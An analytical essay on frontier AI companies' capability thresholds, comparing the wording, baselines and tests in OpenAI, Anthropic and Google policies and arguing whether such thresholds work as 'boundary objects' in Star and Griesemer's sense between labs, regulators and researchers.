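# Capability thresholds as boundary objects between AI labs, regulators and researchers

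## What is a capability threshold, and who uses one?

A capability threshold is a description of a dangerous ability that an AI model might have. A company publishes the description in advance and commits to stronger safeguards once one of its models has the ability. These commitments appear in the company's frontier safety policy, which also lists the dangerous abilities it tests for. METR, the research organisation that proposed such policies in 2023, surveyed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. The abilities mentioned most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

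### One threshold, step by step

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what that person could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards in place before releasing it.

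The quantity in the first half of the rule is uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is whatever tools the person would have without the model. As a formula:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

Suppose one novice in a hundred would succeed with the tools of 2021 and five in a hundred would succeed with the model. The uplift would be four percentage points, or a fivefold increase, and OpenAI's wording gives no way to tell whether either figure is "meaningful". The 2021 baseline also matters because it predates ChatGPT. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous year's tools, a long run of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single release showing much uplift. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that it expected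 coming models to reach its High threshold, Fortune (2025) called the concern "novice uplift".

OpenAI measures proxies for this ability, because nobody can test it directly without giving novices a model and waiting to see whether they produce a weapon. Most of the proxies are automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score the company sets beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower evidence, such as laboratory studies and probing by outside experts, can supplement these tests.

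OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, contains a full worked example of a capability threshold. OpenAI hypothesizes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack, especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. OpenAI uses four sets of questions as a proxy for that skill and bases the cut-offs on human experts' scores.

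| Question set | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology troubleshooting questions, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| 108 questions on errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

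Astra beat three of the four cut-offs, though it needed an adjustment to do so on the multiple-choice set. The model declined to answer many of those questions, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer so that safety training does not hide an ability. The choice of cut-off matters as much as the adjustment. OpenAI uses roughly the 80th percentile of the experts for the other three sets, but for the multiple-choice set it uses the answers that most experts agreed on, which is a harder standard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the 80th percentile on that set as 63%, which Astra matched without the adjustment. OpenAI also suspects that two of the four sets have become too easy to tell one new model from another, and is considering dropping them.

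The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. No score is decisive by itself; the group considers the results alongside any other evidence it has and can ask for more. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects under the oversight of a board committee.

Much of this work involves ruling out a threshold, or showing with enough confidence that a model has not crossed it. Question sets are better suited to this than to proving that a model has crossed one. If a model cannot explain why an experiment failed, it probably cannot coach a novice through one, but a novice might still fail in the lab with help from a model that explains every failure. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, OpenAI accepts that some tests can help rule out a threshold but that a high score does not establish that a model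 has reached it. Even a low score leaves some doubt, because the same model may do better later with improved prompting or added tools.

A company that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold may treat it as if it has, which is called a precautionary designation. OpenAI made one for biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but reasoned that several minor increases in ability could together put a model over the threshold. Fourteen months later, Astra's High rating in biology was still precautionary, and OpenAI said that laboratory studies might change it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra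 in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on Astra if that work did not meet stricter security rules. The biology rule is written to apply if a model can meaningfully help a novice, but in practice OpenAI comes closer to applying it unless it can show that the model can't.

The safeguards that a threshold triggers are easier to observe. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse requests for help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed instructions for research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier scanned all traffic for biology and passed any matches to a second model, which assessed whether the answer was safe to show the user. Staff could ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the content it should have stopped, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

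OpenAI requires safeguards to be ready before release for models at High, and while the model is still in development for those at Critical. In 2025 it had not yet specified safeguards for Critical, so it committed to halting further development at that level until it had. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that doing so adds no meaningful risk overall, that it makes the change public and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

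The wording of OpenAI's High threshold dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its rules, but the company still applied the High and Critical levels to Astra in September.

### Compute, risk, capability and outcome

A model's capabilities are only one thing a threshold could measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, describes four kinds.

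A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. Companies can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but it is a crude guide to danger, since better training methods can make a small model dangerous and many large models may be harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

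A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, usually expressed as a probability and a size of harm. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a limit on how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage.

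OpenAI's High level is a capability threshold. An outcome threshold starts with the catastrophe to be prevented. Meta names outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known medium-impact biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and then describes scenarios that could lead to them. In one, small groups of such people can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. METR still counts Meta among the nine companies with capability thresholds, reasonably, because what a model enables depends on what it can do.

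According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies settled on capability thresholds largely because a model's abilities indicate danger better than a count of computing operations does, and companies can test for them today. Estimates of AI risk remain very unreliable. Aviation regulators can calculate risk from long records of failures, but AI companies have almost no history of catastrophes and cannot assume that the first one will resemble anything they have modelled. Koessler and colleagues, who worked at an independent research centre, reached much the same view of the measurement problem.

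Koessler and colleagues also noted that risk thresholds are difficult to set because whoever sets one must decide, in writing, how much harm is acceptable in return for which benefits. A company can set a capability threshold without stating how much harm it accepts. They wanted companies to choose a risk limit first, trace the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, find the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make that ability the capability threshold. Companies would then base day-to-day decisions on the capability threshold and use the risk limit to justify it. Without a risk limit, it is hard to know whether a threshold such as High is set at the right level. In 2024, they found no sign that companies had clear risk limits.

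### A trigger, a duty and a claim

Companies, regulators and researchers all use capability thresholds, and each group has a different job for them.

A company with a release date needs a trigger that tells it what must be ready by then. When OpenAI introduced the current version of its framework, it described High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". A trigger can be rough, and "we can't rule it out" is a good enough reason to treat a model as High. If OpenAI is wrong, it does some extra engineering and some biology students get unhelpful answers, which the company may reasonably prefer to waiting for a laboratory study to finish.

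Regulators need duties that they can check from outside a company. An official can rarely repeat a virology test, but can find out whether a company published its thresholds, ran the tests it named and had the safeguards on when it released the model. California and the EU now expect large developers to define thresholds of some kind, as sixteen companies had already promised to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit these requirements. OpenAI's High threshold for biology reappears there as "Tier 2", with the same wording except that "novice" is no longer in quotation marks.

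OpenAI describes the ability the same way in the *Preparedness Framework* and in its document for regulators, but it defines harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The document for regulators includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses, so the dollar amounts differ by at least a factor of 100.

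A researcher needs a claim that could turn out to be false. OpenAI's High threshold can be turned into the claim that people with basic training who have the model will complete the steps towards a known biological threat more often than similar people who have only the tools of 2021. Before running the study, the researcher must decide who counts as a novice, which harmless tasks can stand in for the dangerous ones, how long the participants get and how large a difference would be meaningful. OpenAI's definition specifies only loosely who counts as a novice and leaves the other decisions open. A precautionary designation is little help, because a company that treats a model as High as a precaution has not claimed that the model fits the definition, so there is no claim for an experiment to refute.

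The groups overlap, since AI companies employ researchers and invite outside evaluators to test their models. But their jobs are distinct, and they can interpret the same statement differently. Inside OpenAI, for example, the statement that Astra is High in biology means that the safeguards have to be on. An official can take it to mean that OpenAI has placed the model in a published tier and must do whatever it promised for that tier. A researcher may hear a claim about what novices can do with Astra, which OpenAI has stopped short of making. It is an open question whether they agree on anything beyond the wording.

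## What is a boundary object, and how can one be recognised?

A boundary object is something that several groups use in their own ways while recognising it as the same thing, so that they can work together without agreeing on its meaning. The idea comes from science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and engineers work. Its best-known source is Star and Griesemer (1989), *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of the early decades of a natural history museum in California. Star and Griesemer found that the museum's work went on without a consensus, contrary to the common assumption that scientists cooperate because nature has forced them to agree.

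### The museum at Berkeley

Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California in 1908. She paid for the building, salaries and expeditions, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens herself. She chose Joseph Grinnell, a zoologist who had a theory he wanted to work out, as the museum's first director.

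Darwin had said little about the environmental forces behind natural selection. Grinnell believed that the environment evolved and that this drove selection. To study this process, he had to know which animals lived where, in which season and under what conditions, and he needed comparable records over decades. A specimen was of little use to him without that information. He also wanted to make Berkeley a centre of scientific authority on the West Coast.

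Alexander had little interest in the theory. She saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a careful record of it. The amateur collectors felt much the same. They enjoyed the expeditions and hoped that a link with professional scientists would strengthen their conservation campaigns. Trappers mostly wanted money. Alexander complained to Grinnell that it was nearly impossible to stop trappers from killing animals with a blow to the head, which broke the skull, and that they resented the extra care the museum demanded in skinning. The university's administrators were trying to catch up with the older universities of the East, and judged the museum by the funds and prestige it brought in. When Alexander took offence at a letter in which the university's president discussed her work in terms of dollars, Grinnell told her to make allowances for him.

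A single bobcat could therefore be a data point for Grinnell, a piece of vanishing California for Alexander and a sale for the trapper who brought it in. Grinnell gave the collectors a procedure rather than trying to win everyone over to his own view of the animal. They had to record the time, the habitat and the exact place where they caught each animal, including the county and altitude. They numbered everything from an expedition in a single series and kept notes in a standard format. In a handout, Grinnell told his students to attend "minutely to proper punctuation" and to write full notes even if much of the information seemed pointless, because nobody could foresee what later researchers would need.

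The museum's zoologists used these records to study how animals' ranges related to their environment. They listed the species found at each location and mapped where each species' range ended. They then mapped environmental conditions, laid these maps over the animal maps, and looked for the conditions whose limits most closely matched those of the ranges. A collector could contribute to this work by filling in a notebook properly, without having heard of the theory.

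Star and Griesemer attribute much of the museum's success to this emphasis on how to collect, which left everyone free to disagree about the purpose of collecting. The rules had to be strict enough to produce reliable data and simple enough to follow for people camping in the wilderness, often for pleasure. Trappers needed even less persuading, since the museum could pay them in cash or trade them edible animals for scientifically interesting ones.

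Most of the groups wanted to preserve California's nature, and all of them accepted in practice that specimens should arrive intact and well labelled. Cooperation without consensus here meant that they agreed narrowly on what to hand over, but not on what the specimens were for.

### The definition and the four types

According to Star and Griesemer, the groups needed both standard methods and things they could all refer to. These things emerged from the work without any one person designing them. A boundary object is "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". It is loosely structured when the groups use it in common and tightly structured when a single group uses it for its own work.

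California was a boundary object. Everyone at the museum used the same outline of the state, but collectors filled it with campsites, trails and good places to find animals, while biologists filled it with shaded "life zones", an ecological classification. With the shared outline, both groups could refer to the same territory without adopting each other's map.

Star and Griesemer describe four types, and warn that the list is incomplete and that real cases mix them.

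| Type | What it is | Example | Difference it helps groups to manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | A museum or library | They study different units |
| Ideal type | A description vague enough to adapt to many cases, and accurate for none of them | A species | They work at different levels of abstraction |
| Coincident boundaries | Things with the same outline and different contents | The maps of California | They have different goals and collect different data |
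| Standardised form | A fixed set of questions for people who work far apart | The form that a collector filled in for each animal | Their local circumstances vary |

Of the types in the table, a capability threshold most resembles an ideal type. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to a generic novice and to known threats in general, so each group can fill in the details for its own purposes. This resemblance is only a reason to look further, because almost any vague description would fit the same row.

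### Why flexible meaning is not enough

Star wrote in her 2010 essay *This is Not a Boundary Object* that many people who borrowed the concept had taken only the easiest part of it, interpretive flexibility, which means that an object can mean different things to different groups. The essay also appears in German in Star (2017), *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*. After her talks, people kept asking whether everything was a boundary object. If interpretive flexibility were the only criterion, more or less everything would be, since listeners can understand any word in more than one way.

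One of the two further parts of her model is shared work, meaning that the object has to arise from what the groups need in order to do something together. Star thought it was not very useful to observe that the American flag means many things to many people. She would rather have studied how the people who make, advertise and distribute flags manage to work together. Single words rarely qualify as boundary objects either, though a few words on the Rosetta Stone might if archaeologists and classicists had to collaborate to interpret them. Star considered the concept most useful at the scale of organisations.

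The remaining part is movement between a vague and a specific version of the object. The groups share the vague version. When one group needs the object for its own work, it makes it more specific, then goes back to the vague version to deal with the others. Star had seen this in the history of brain surgery. David Ferrier, a nineteenth-century physiologist, mapped the functions of a monkey's brain by applying electric current to its surface. He lacked human subjects, so he copied the areas onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining the traffic in Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. The map was still a great success. Physicians and laboratory scientists could both point to it when they talked to each other, and they adapted it when they needed a real map for an operation or to study an injury.

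Successful cooperation around a boundary object doesn't show that the object is accurate. Two professions coordinated their work using Ferrier's map, even though it was wrong about the anatomy. Companies, regulators and researchers could likewise organise a good deal of useful work around a capability threshold that is in the wrong place, with the real danger starting well below or well above it.

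### How boundary objects harden into standards

A loosely defined boundary object can become a standard, which everyone is supposed to apply in the same way. Star argues that, over time, administrators or regulators often try to control the movement between the common version and the local ones, and to make the two equivalent. This has happened in digital mapping. Older maps let different groups draw the same area differently, but many geographic information systems replace them with a single set of coordinates and database entries.

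Every standard leaves something out, and the people who run it usually end up with what Star calls a residual category, such as "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". In Victorian England, doctors studying epilepsy had patients' families record seizures on printed sheets with checklists for symptoms and times. The families, all of them poor, did their best to comply. They also wrote in the margins that one patient had eaten too much hot soup the day before, and that another had been out in the night air. The families evidently thought these things mattered, but the sheets had no place for them and the doctors disregarded them.

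In the Berkeley archive, Star once opened a box of expedition receipts and found a dried-out bluebird, along with a letter from a man who had found it in his front yard and wanted Grinnell to identify it. The bird could not go into the collection because it had no proper label or record of its habitat, but apparently somebody could not bring himself to throw it away.

The things and people that a standard leaves out can give rise to another boundary object if the outsiders find allies and begin to work with them. Administrators may then try to standardise that object too. Star did not think standardisation was bad in itself, and named climate data as a case where it could help humanity enormously. But people who work within a standard can easily miss what it leaves out. If a regulator defined High as a certain score on one set of virology questions, companies' results would become easier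 to compare, but any dangerous skill the questions didn't test would not count towards the rating.

*The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, an online commentary on Star's work, argues that an object that links two groups does not necessarily link a third, and that it can stop working when the groups' needs or relations change. A capability threshold could therefore work well between a company and its evaluators but badly between either of them and a regulator.

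### The objection about power

Critics argue that the concept makes cooperation look more equal than it is, since one group writes the form that another has to fill in. In 2010, Chris Kimble and two colleagues objected that the usual accounts of boundary objects were too mechanical and ignored the politics between groups. The information scientist Isto Huvila argued in 2011, using archaeological reports as an example, that making a boundary object is always partly an exercise of dominance.

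The museum case offers the critics plenty of evidence. Alexander hired and fired the staff and approved spending in minute detail, and Grinnell wrote the procedures. Star and Griesemer admit that their account has a "managerial bias", which arose because the university kept the papers of people like Grinnell and Alexander in its central archives, while collectors' records were scattered. They know of the trapper's annoyance only from Alexander's letter about it. They also list other ways of dealing with conflicting views, including coercion and silencing, and credit an anonymous referee with pointing out the limits of a model built on cooperation.

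Star and Griesemer reply that Grinnell depended on people who could walk away, so he had to keep his demands modest, and the collectors' pleasures stayed almost untouched. They even claim that protocols which simply impose one group's vision on the rest "are sure to fail".

That claim is too strong, and Star's epilepsy case is a counterexample. The families had sick relatives and no alternative, so the doctors could ignore the notes in the margins and still get their data. An imposed form can last a long time if the people who fill it in need something badly enough. A better defence is that Star's later work gives critics a way to study power, by looking at who set the standard and what ended up in the residual category. On this view, calling something a boundary object leaves open whether the arrangement is fair. That question applies to capability thresholds because the companies wrote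 the first ones and still choose most of the wording.

### Rival explanations

Several other theories explain how people manage with vague or incomplete agreements. They overlap with Star's but predict different behaviour.

Eric Eisenberg, a scholar of organisational communication, introduced the idea of strategic ambiguity in 1984. A speaker deliberately chooses vague words so that different audiences can each hear something they like and the speaker can later deny having meant any one of them. If this explains the wording of a threshold, the company that wrote it should resist clarifying it, especially where a precise statement would be burdensome to honour. If the threshold is a boundary object in Star's sense, the company has little reason to mind when an evaluator or a regulator works out a more exact version, because that is how each group uses it.

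In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorized agreements. Judges with incompatible philosophies can often agree on who should win a case, and they avoid conflict by leaving their deeper reasons out of the judgment. Sunstein also discussed people who accept an abstract principle while disagreeing about particular cases, but agreement on outcomes is what distinguishes his theory. Giving a company, a regulator and a researcher the same evidence about one model could test whether his theory or the idea of a boundary object better describes a capability threshold. If they agree that the model is over the threshold but give different reasons, Sunstein's theory fits better. If the threshold is a boundary object, they could agree on its description and still disagree on whether the model fits it.

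Peter Galison, a historian of physics, studied how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders talk to each other. He compared them to peoples who meet to trade and develop a pidgin, a simplified common language. In such a trading zone, regular contact should make the shared language richer, and newcomers may eventually be trained in it as a field of its own. So if AI companies and outside evaluators are in a trading zone, their technical vocabulary should converge as they work together. But groups can use a boundary object without developing a common language, as the trapper and the theorist did, and groups that hardly ever meet can go on using the same object for years.

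The last rival concerns an earlier stage of cooperation. Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, observes that the standard examples of boundary objects, such as forms and maps, already have a settled structure. She says that groups without one start by making temporary things to argue over while they work out who does what. These boundary negotiating artifacts change as the argument develops, and the groups may abandon them afterwards. Lee's account would suit a threshold that a company rewrites after every dispute, whereas a boundary object should keep a recognisable identity through the disputes.

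The theory that best describes a threshold can change over time. A company could draft a threshold as something to negotiate over, and regulators and researchers could then build their own procedures around it. By that point the company may also have found the vague wording convenient and started defending it for Eisenberg's reasons.

### Earlier uses in AI policy

Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) applies the concept to the word "safety" and compares two American documents. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) treats safety as preventing harm in ordinary use, including discrimination. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed soon after Wang wrote, mainly addressed mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Even so, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put civil rights, jobs and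 biological security under the same heading, and Wang regards it as the joint product of communities that understood safety differently.

In Wang's view, seeing safety as a boundary object makes it easier to contest. Kamala Harris contested it at the British AI safety summit in 2023, when she asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs does not face an existential threat too. A drawback, according to Wang, is that people worried about China and people worried about human extinction can both support limits on chip exports in the name of safety, without discussing the possibility that rivalry with China makes catastrophe more likely.

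The case for "safety" as a boundary object is incomplete by Star's later standard. Wang shows that the word has several meanings and that people with different concerns have supported the same measures. It is less clear that these people move between a shared version of it and their own, as the users of Ferrier's map did. "Safety" is also close to the kind of single word that Star thought other theories handled better. A capability threshold is a more promising candidate because it comes with tests, safeguards and people whose job is to apply it.

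*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that kind of work. It examines the EU's AI Act, particularly its regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where developers can try out AI systems and get feedback from regulators. The Act states its requirements in general terms, which standards bodies and officials then spell out for particular technologies. Engineers turn the result into software and tests. Both steps require interpretation, and companies complain that they cannot tell what compliance requires.

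Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that this uncertainty is a burden, but argue that lawmakers cannot remove all of it in advance and should not try to. Within reasonable limits, it gives developers, auditors and officials room to negotiate what an abstract requirement should mean in practice. Their "bathtub", a type of diagram from sociology, shows how this could improve the law. The European Commission puts pressure on companies, which adjust their practices. Intermediaries such as the EU's AI Office collect what the companies have learned and pass it to the Commission, which can then amend the rules. Legal certainty remains the goal, but fixing the details too early is dangerous. Besides Star's concept, the paper draws on Lee's boundary negotiating artifacts, which makes sense for rules whose technical standards are unfinished.

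Vagueness helps regulators learn only if someone collects the different interpretations and takes them to whoever can change the rule. Under the AI Act that is a public body, but for a frontier safety policy it is usually the company, which has its own interest in how the threshold is read. The benefit Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see in an unfinished law may therefore be smaller for an unfinished company policy, unless outsiders can see the interpretations too.

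Neither work is about capability thresholds. They make it plausible that the concept of a boundary object is useful for AI policy, but do not establish whether it fits these thresholds.

### Four tests

Whether a capability threshold is a boundary object depends on what people do with it, which documents and events can show.

| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A common form persists | The same description turns up in the documents of different groups and survives revisions | Each group has its own text, or the wording changes with every dispute |
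| Groups have sharper local versions | Each group turns the description into its own cut-offs, checklists or experiments, and returns to the common wording to deal with the others | Groups only repeat the loose wording |
| Joint work proceeds | Groups complete something that needs more than one of them, such as an outside evaluation that a company uses in a release decision | Groups mention the threshold but do nothing together with it |
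| The parties know about their differences | One group can describe another's reading correctly, or they discuss the difference before relying on the threshold | A group finds out about another's reading only afterwards, and objects |

The common form, the local versions and the joint work all come from Star. The test of whether the parties know about their differences is an addition to her theory. It is meant to separate useful ambiguity from hidden disagreement, in which two parties unknowingly rely on different readings of the same words and at least one would object if it knew. Star asks whether the work continues, but it can continue smoothly while a disagreement goes unnoticed.

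The main figures at the museum would have passed this test. Alexander knew that trappers saw only the commercial value of a skin, and Grinnell knew that the president cared about money. They discussed this in their letters and carried on working. Less is known about the trappers, but a trapper who had never heard of Grinnell's theory would hardly have objected on learning of it. The definition includes the objection because not knowing how another group reads the object is harmless if nobody would mind finding out.

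Star also describes a case close to hidden disagreement. In the early 1990s she was studying a computer system that biologists were supposed to use to share data about a species of worm. When she telephoned laboratories to ask whether they were using it, they said yes and invited her to come and watch, which sometimes meant flying from England to Vancouver. On several occasions she arrived to find that nobody there could show it to her. When she pressed them, they explained that by "using it" they meant they were just about to. Star did not think they were lying. She and the biologists had both been content with the word "use" until she needed to watch someone using the system.

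If one party notices the difference and keeps quiet, only the other party is unaware of the disagreement. This is closer to strategic ambiguity, and the unaware party has more reason to complain.

Hidden disagreement is hard to prove from public documents. A regulator that says nothing about a company's reading of a threshold may accept that reading or may not know about it. The best evidence comes from disputes, when one party learns how another has been reading the threshold and the first party's reaction can be compared with what it wrote before.

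## Do the companies' thresholds mean the same thing?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research, but their thresholds describe different people doing different things and measure the danger against different baselines. AI companies should be the group most likely to agree on what a threshold means, since they build similar models, worry about similar disasters and read each other's policies.

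All three companies have been updating their policies during 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI has been revising its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels, and version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but found that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses a new model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

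The Google entries in the table use the September 2025 wording, the version METR surveyed. The entry on AI research is the most likely to have changed, because Google merged that area with misalignment in April.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with | Ability or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: Anthropic, known weapons | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Ability |
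| Biology: Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Ability |
| Biology: OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known threats | Tools of 2021 | Ability |
| Biology: OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or let the model make one by itself | Not stated | Ability |
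| Biology: Google | People with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks in a set of reference scenarios | No generative AI | Both: help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber: Anthropic | No threshold in this policy | – | – | – |
| Cyber: OpenAI, High | Anyone running cyber operations | Scale them up by automating attacks or the search for exploitable flaws | "Existing bottlenecks" | Ability |
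| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | Nobody | The model breaks into well-defended systems by itself | Not stated | Ability |
| Cyber: Google | Attackers in general | Carry out high-impact attacks | Presumably no generative AI, as in biology | Both, as in biology |
| AI research: Anthropic | Anthropic itself | Replace all its research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Its staff, or the pace without much help from AI | Either |
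| AI research: OpenAI, High | Every OpenAI researcher | Work as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Ability, measured by its effect |
| AI research: OpenAI, Critical | OpenAI itself | Have a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time | The pace of 2024 | Either |
| AI research: Google | Google's research teams | Automate any team that improves AI, or speed up AI progress substantially | The team's cost, or historical rates | Either |

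The names of the levels can mislead anyone comparing policies, because companies use the same name for different levels. Google's "critical" level in biology roughly matches OpenAI's High, since both concern people without exceptional means. OpenAI's Critical is one level higher and concerns new kinds of threat.

### Skill, money and the missing baseline

OpenAI's "novice" is similar to Anthropic's person with a basic technical background, except that OpenAI requires the background to be relevant. A civil engineer has the kind of degree Anthropic gives as an example but may know no biology. Google instead classifies people by their resources, which a highly skilled virologist retired on a small pension may lack and a rich layperson has. In most cases the descriptions will cover the same people, because someone with little training usually lacks a laboratory too, but they differ for the small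 groups who have only one of the two.

The tasks also differ. OpenAI's High level concerns creating a threat, while Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also includes deploying one. Spreading an agent effectively is a separate problem from growing it, so a model that was good only at the laboratory work could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google includes radiological and nuclear weapons in the same area. OpenAI lists those separately as research topics, partly because the work involves classified information, and Anthropic's current thresholds don't cover them.

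The companies also have different sizes of disaster in mind. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the worst harms AI could do, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and says it isn't adopting any legal definition. Its threshold for novel weapons refers to consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. An attack that killed 3,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition but might not be catastrophic by Anthropic's.

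The difference in baselines is the least visible one, but it may be the most important. OpenAI's baseline, "tools of 2021", freezes all technology at that year, while Google's, "no generative AI", removes only generative AI. The two give similar answers for now, but they could diverge if, for example, DNA synthesis machines became much cheaper and easier to use. Under Google's wording, a novice's chances without AI would rise, so the model's measured uplift could shrink. Under OpenAI's wording, the baseline would stay the same, so gains that came from the machines might be attributed to the model.

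Anthropic's policy sets a 2023 baseline only for novel weapons. For known weapons, it covers models that "significantly help" but gives no baseline. Readers could compare a model with the world before chatbots, the models of 2023 or whatever is on sale today, and their choice may determine whether the model meets the threshold.

### A model that helps a student but not a layperson

In a hypothetical example, two people want to make a known biological weapon. One is a biology student with a year of laboratory experience, and the other left school with no science. With ordinary tools and no generative AI, the student has a 1% chance of success. For simplicity, this chance is the same with today's tools as with those of 2021. It rises to 6% with a company's model, M, and to 5% with a rival company's model that is already on the market. The layperson's chance is close to zero in every case.

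Under OpenAI's text, the uplift is five percentage points, or a sixfold increase, and the rival's model makes no difference because it didn't exist in 2021. M is High if five points counts as "meaningful". The layperson's failure is irrelevant because OpenAI's definition of a novice excludes people with no technical background.

The answer is less certain under Anthropic's text. The student's lack of a degree is a small obstacle, since Anthropic gives a degree only as an example of a basic background. The baseline is a bigger obstacle, because M adds five points over a world without AI but only one point over what the student could already buy. M would also have to help with deploying the weapon. Someone at Anthropic could apply the text honestly and reach either conclusion.

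Google's wording requires another number, the amount of expected harm that M adds:

additional expected harm = number of attempts × uplift × harm per success

If ten people like the student try in a decade, and each success kills 1,000 people, M adds 10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 500 expected deaths. If only one person tries, M adds 50, even though its abilities are the same. Google's level gives no figure for severe scale, so Google has to decide whether 50 or 500 is enough, and also estimate how many people want to commit mass murder. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to make that estimate to apply their own thresholds, although they presumably considered it when setting them.

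Two of the other policies that METR collected distinguish more sharply between the student and the layperson. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone of medium skill, such as a person with a scientific education, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone of low skill. M would therefore be High rather than Critical, provided it helped with delivery. The threshold of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, refers to a person with "only introductory biology experience". The student has more experience than that, so M could fall short of the threshold.

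If M raised the student's chances from 1% to 60% and helped at every stage, it would very probably cross the threshold under all three main policies. The companies agree about clear cases like this, but their release decisions tend to concern models near the threshold, like the ones OpenAI rated High as a precaution. For those models, the outcome depends largely on what the wording leaves unstated.

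### Cyber: one company's top level, another's missing row

Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its policy when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. METR had listed them among the threats covered by the previous version, although Anthropic treated them there as something to investigate and set no required safeguards for them. The current policy has thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

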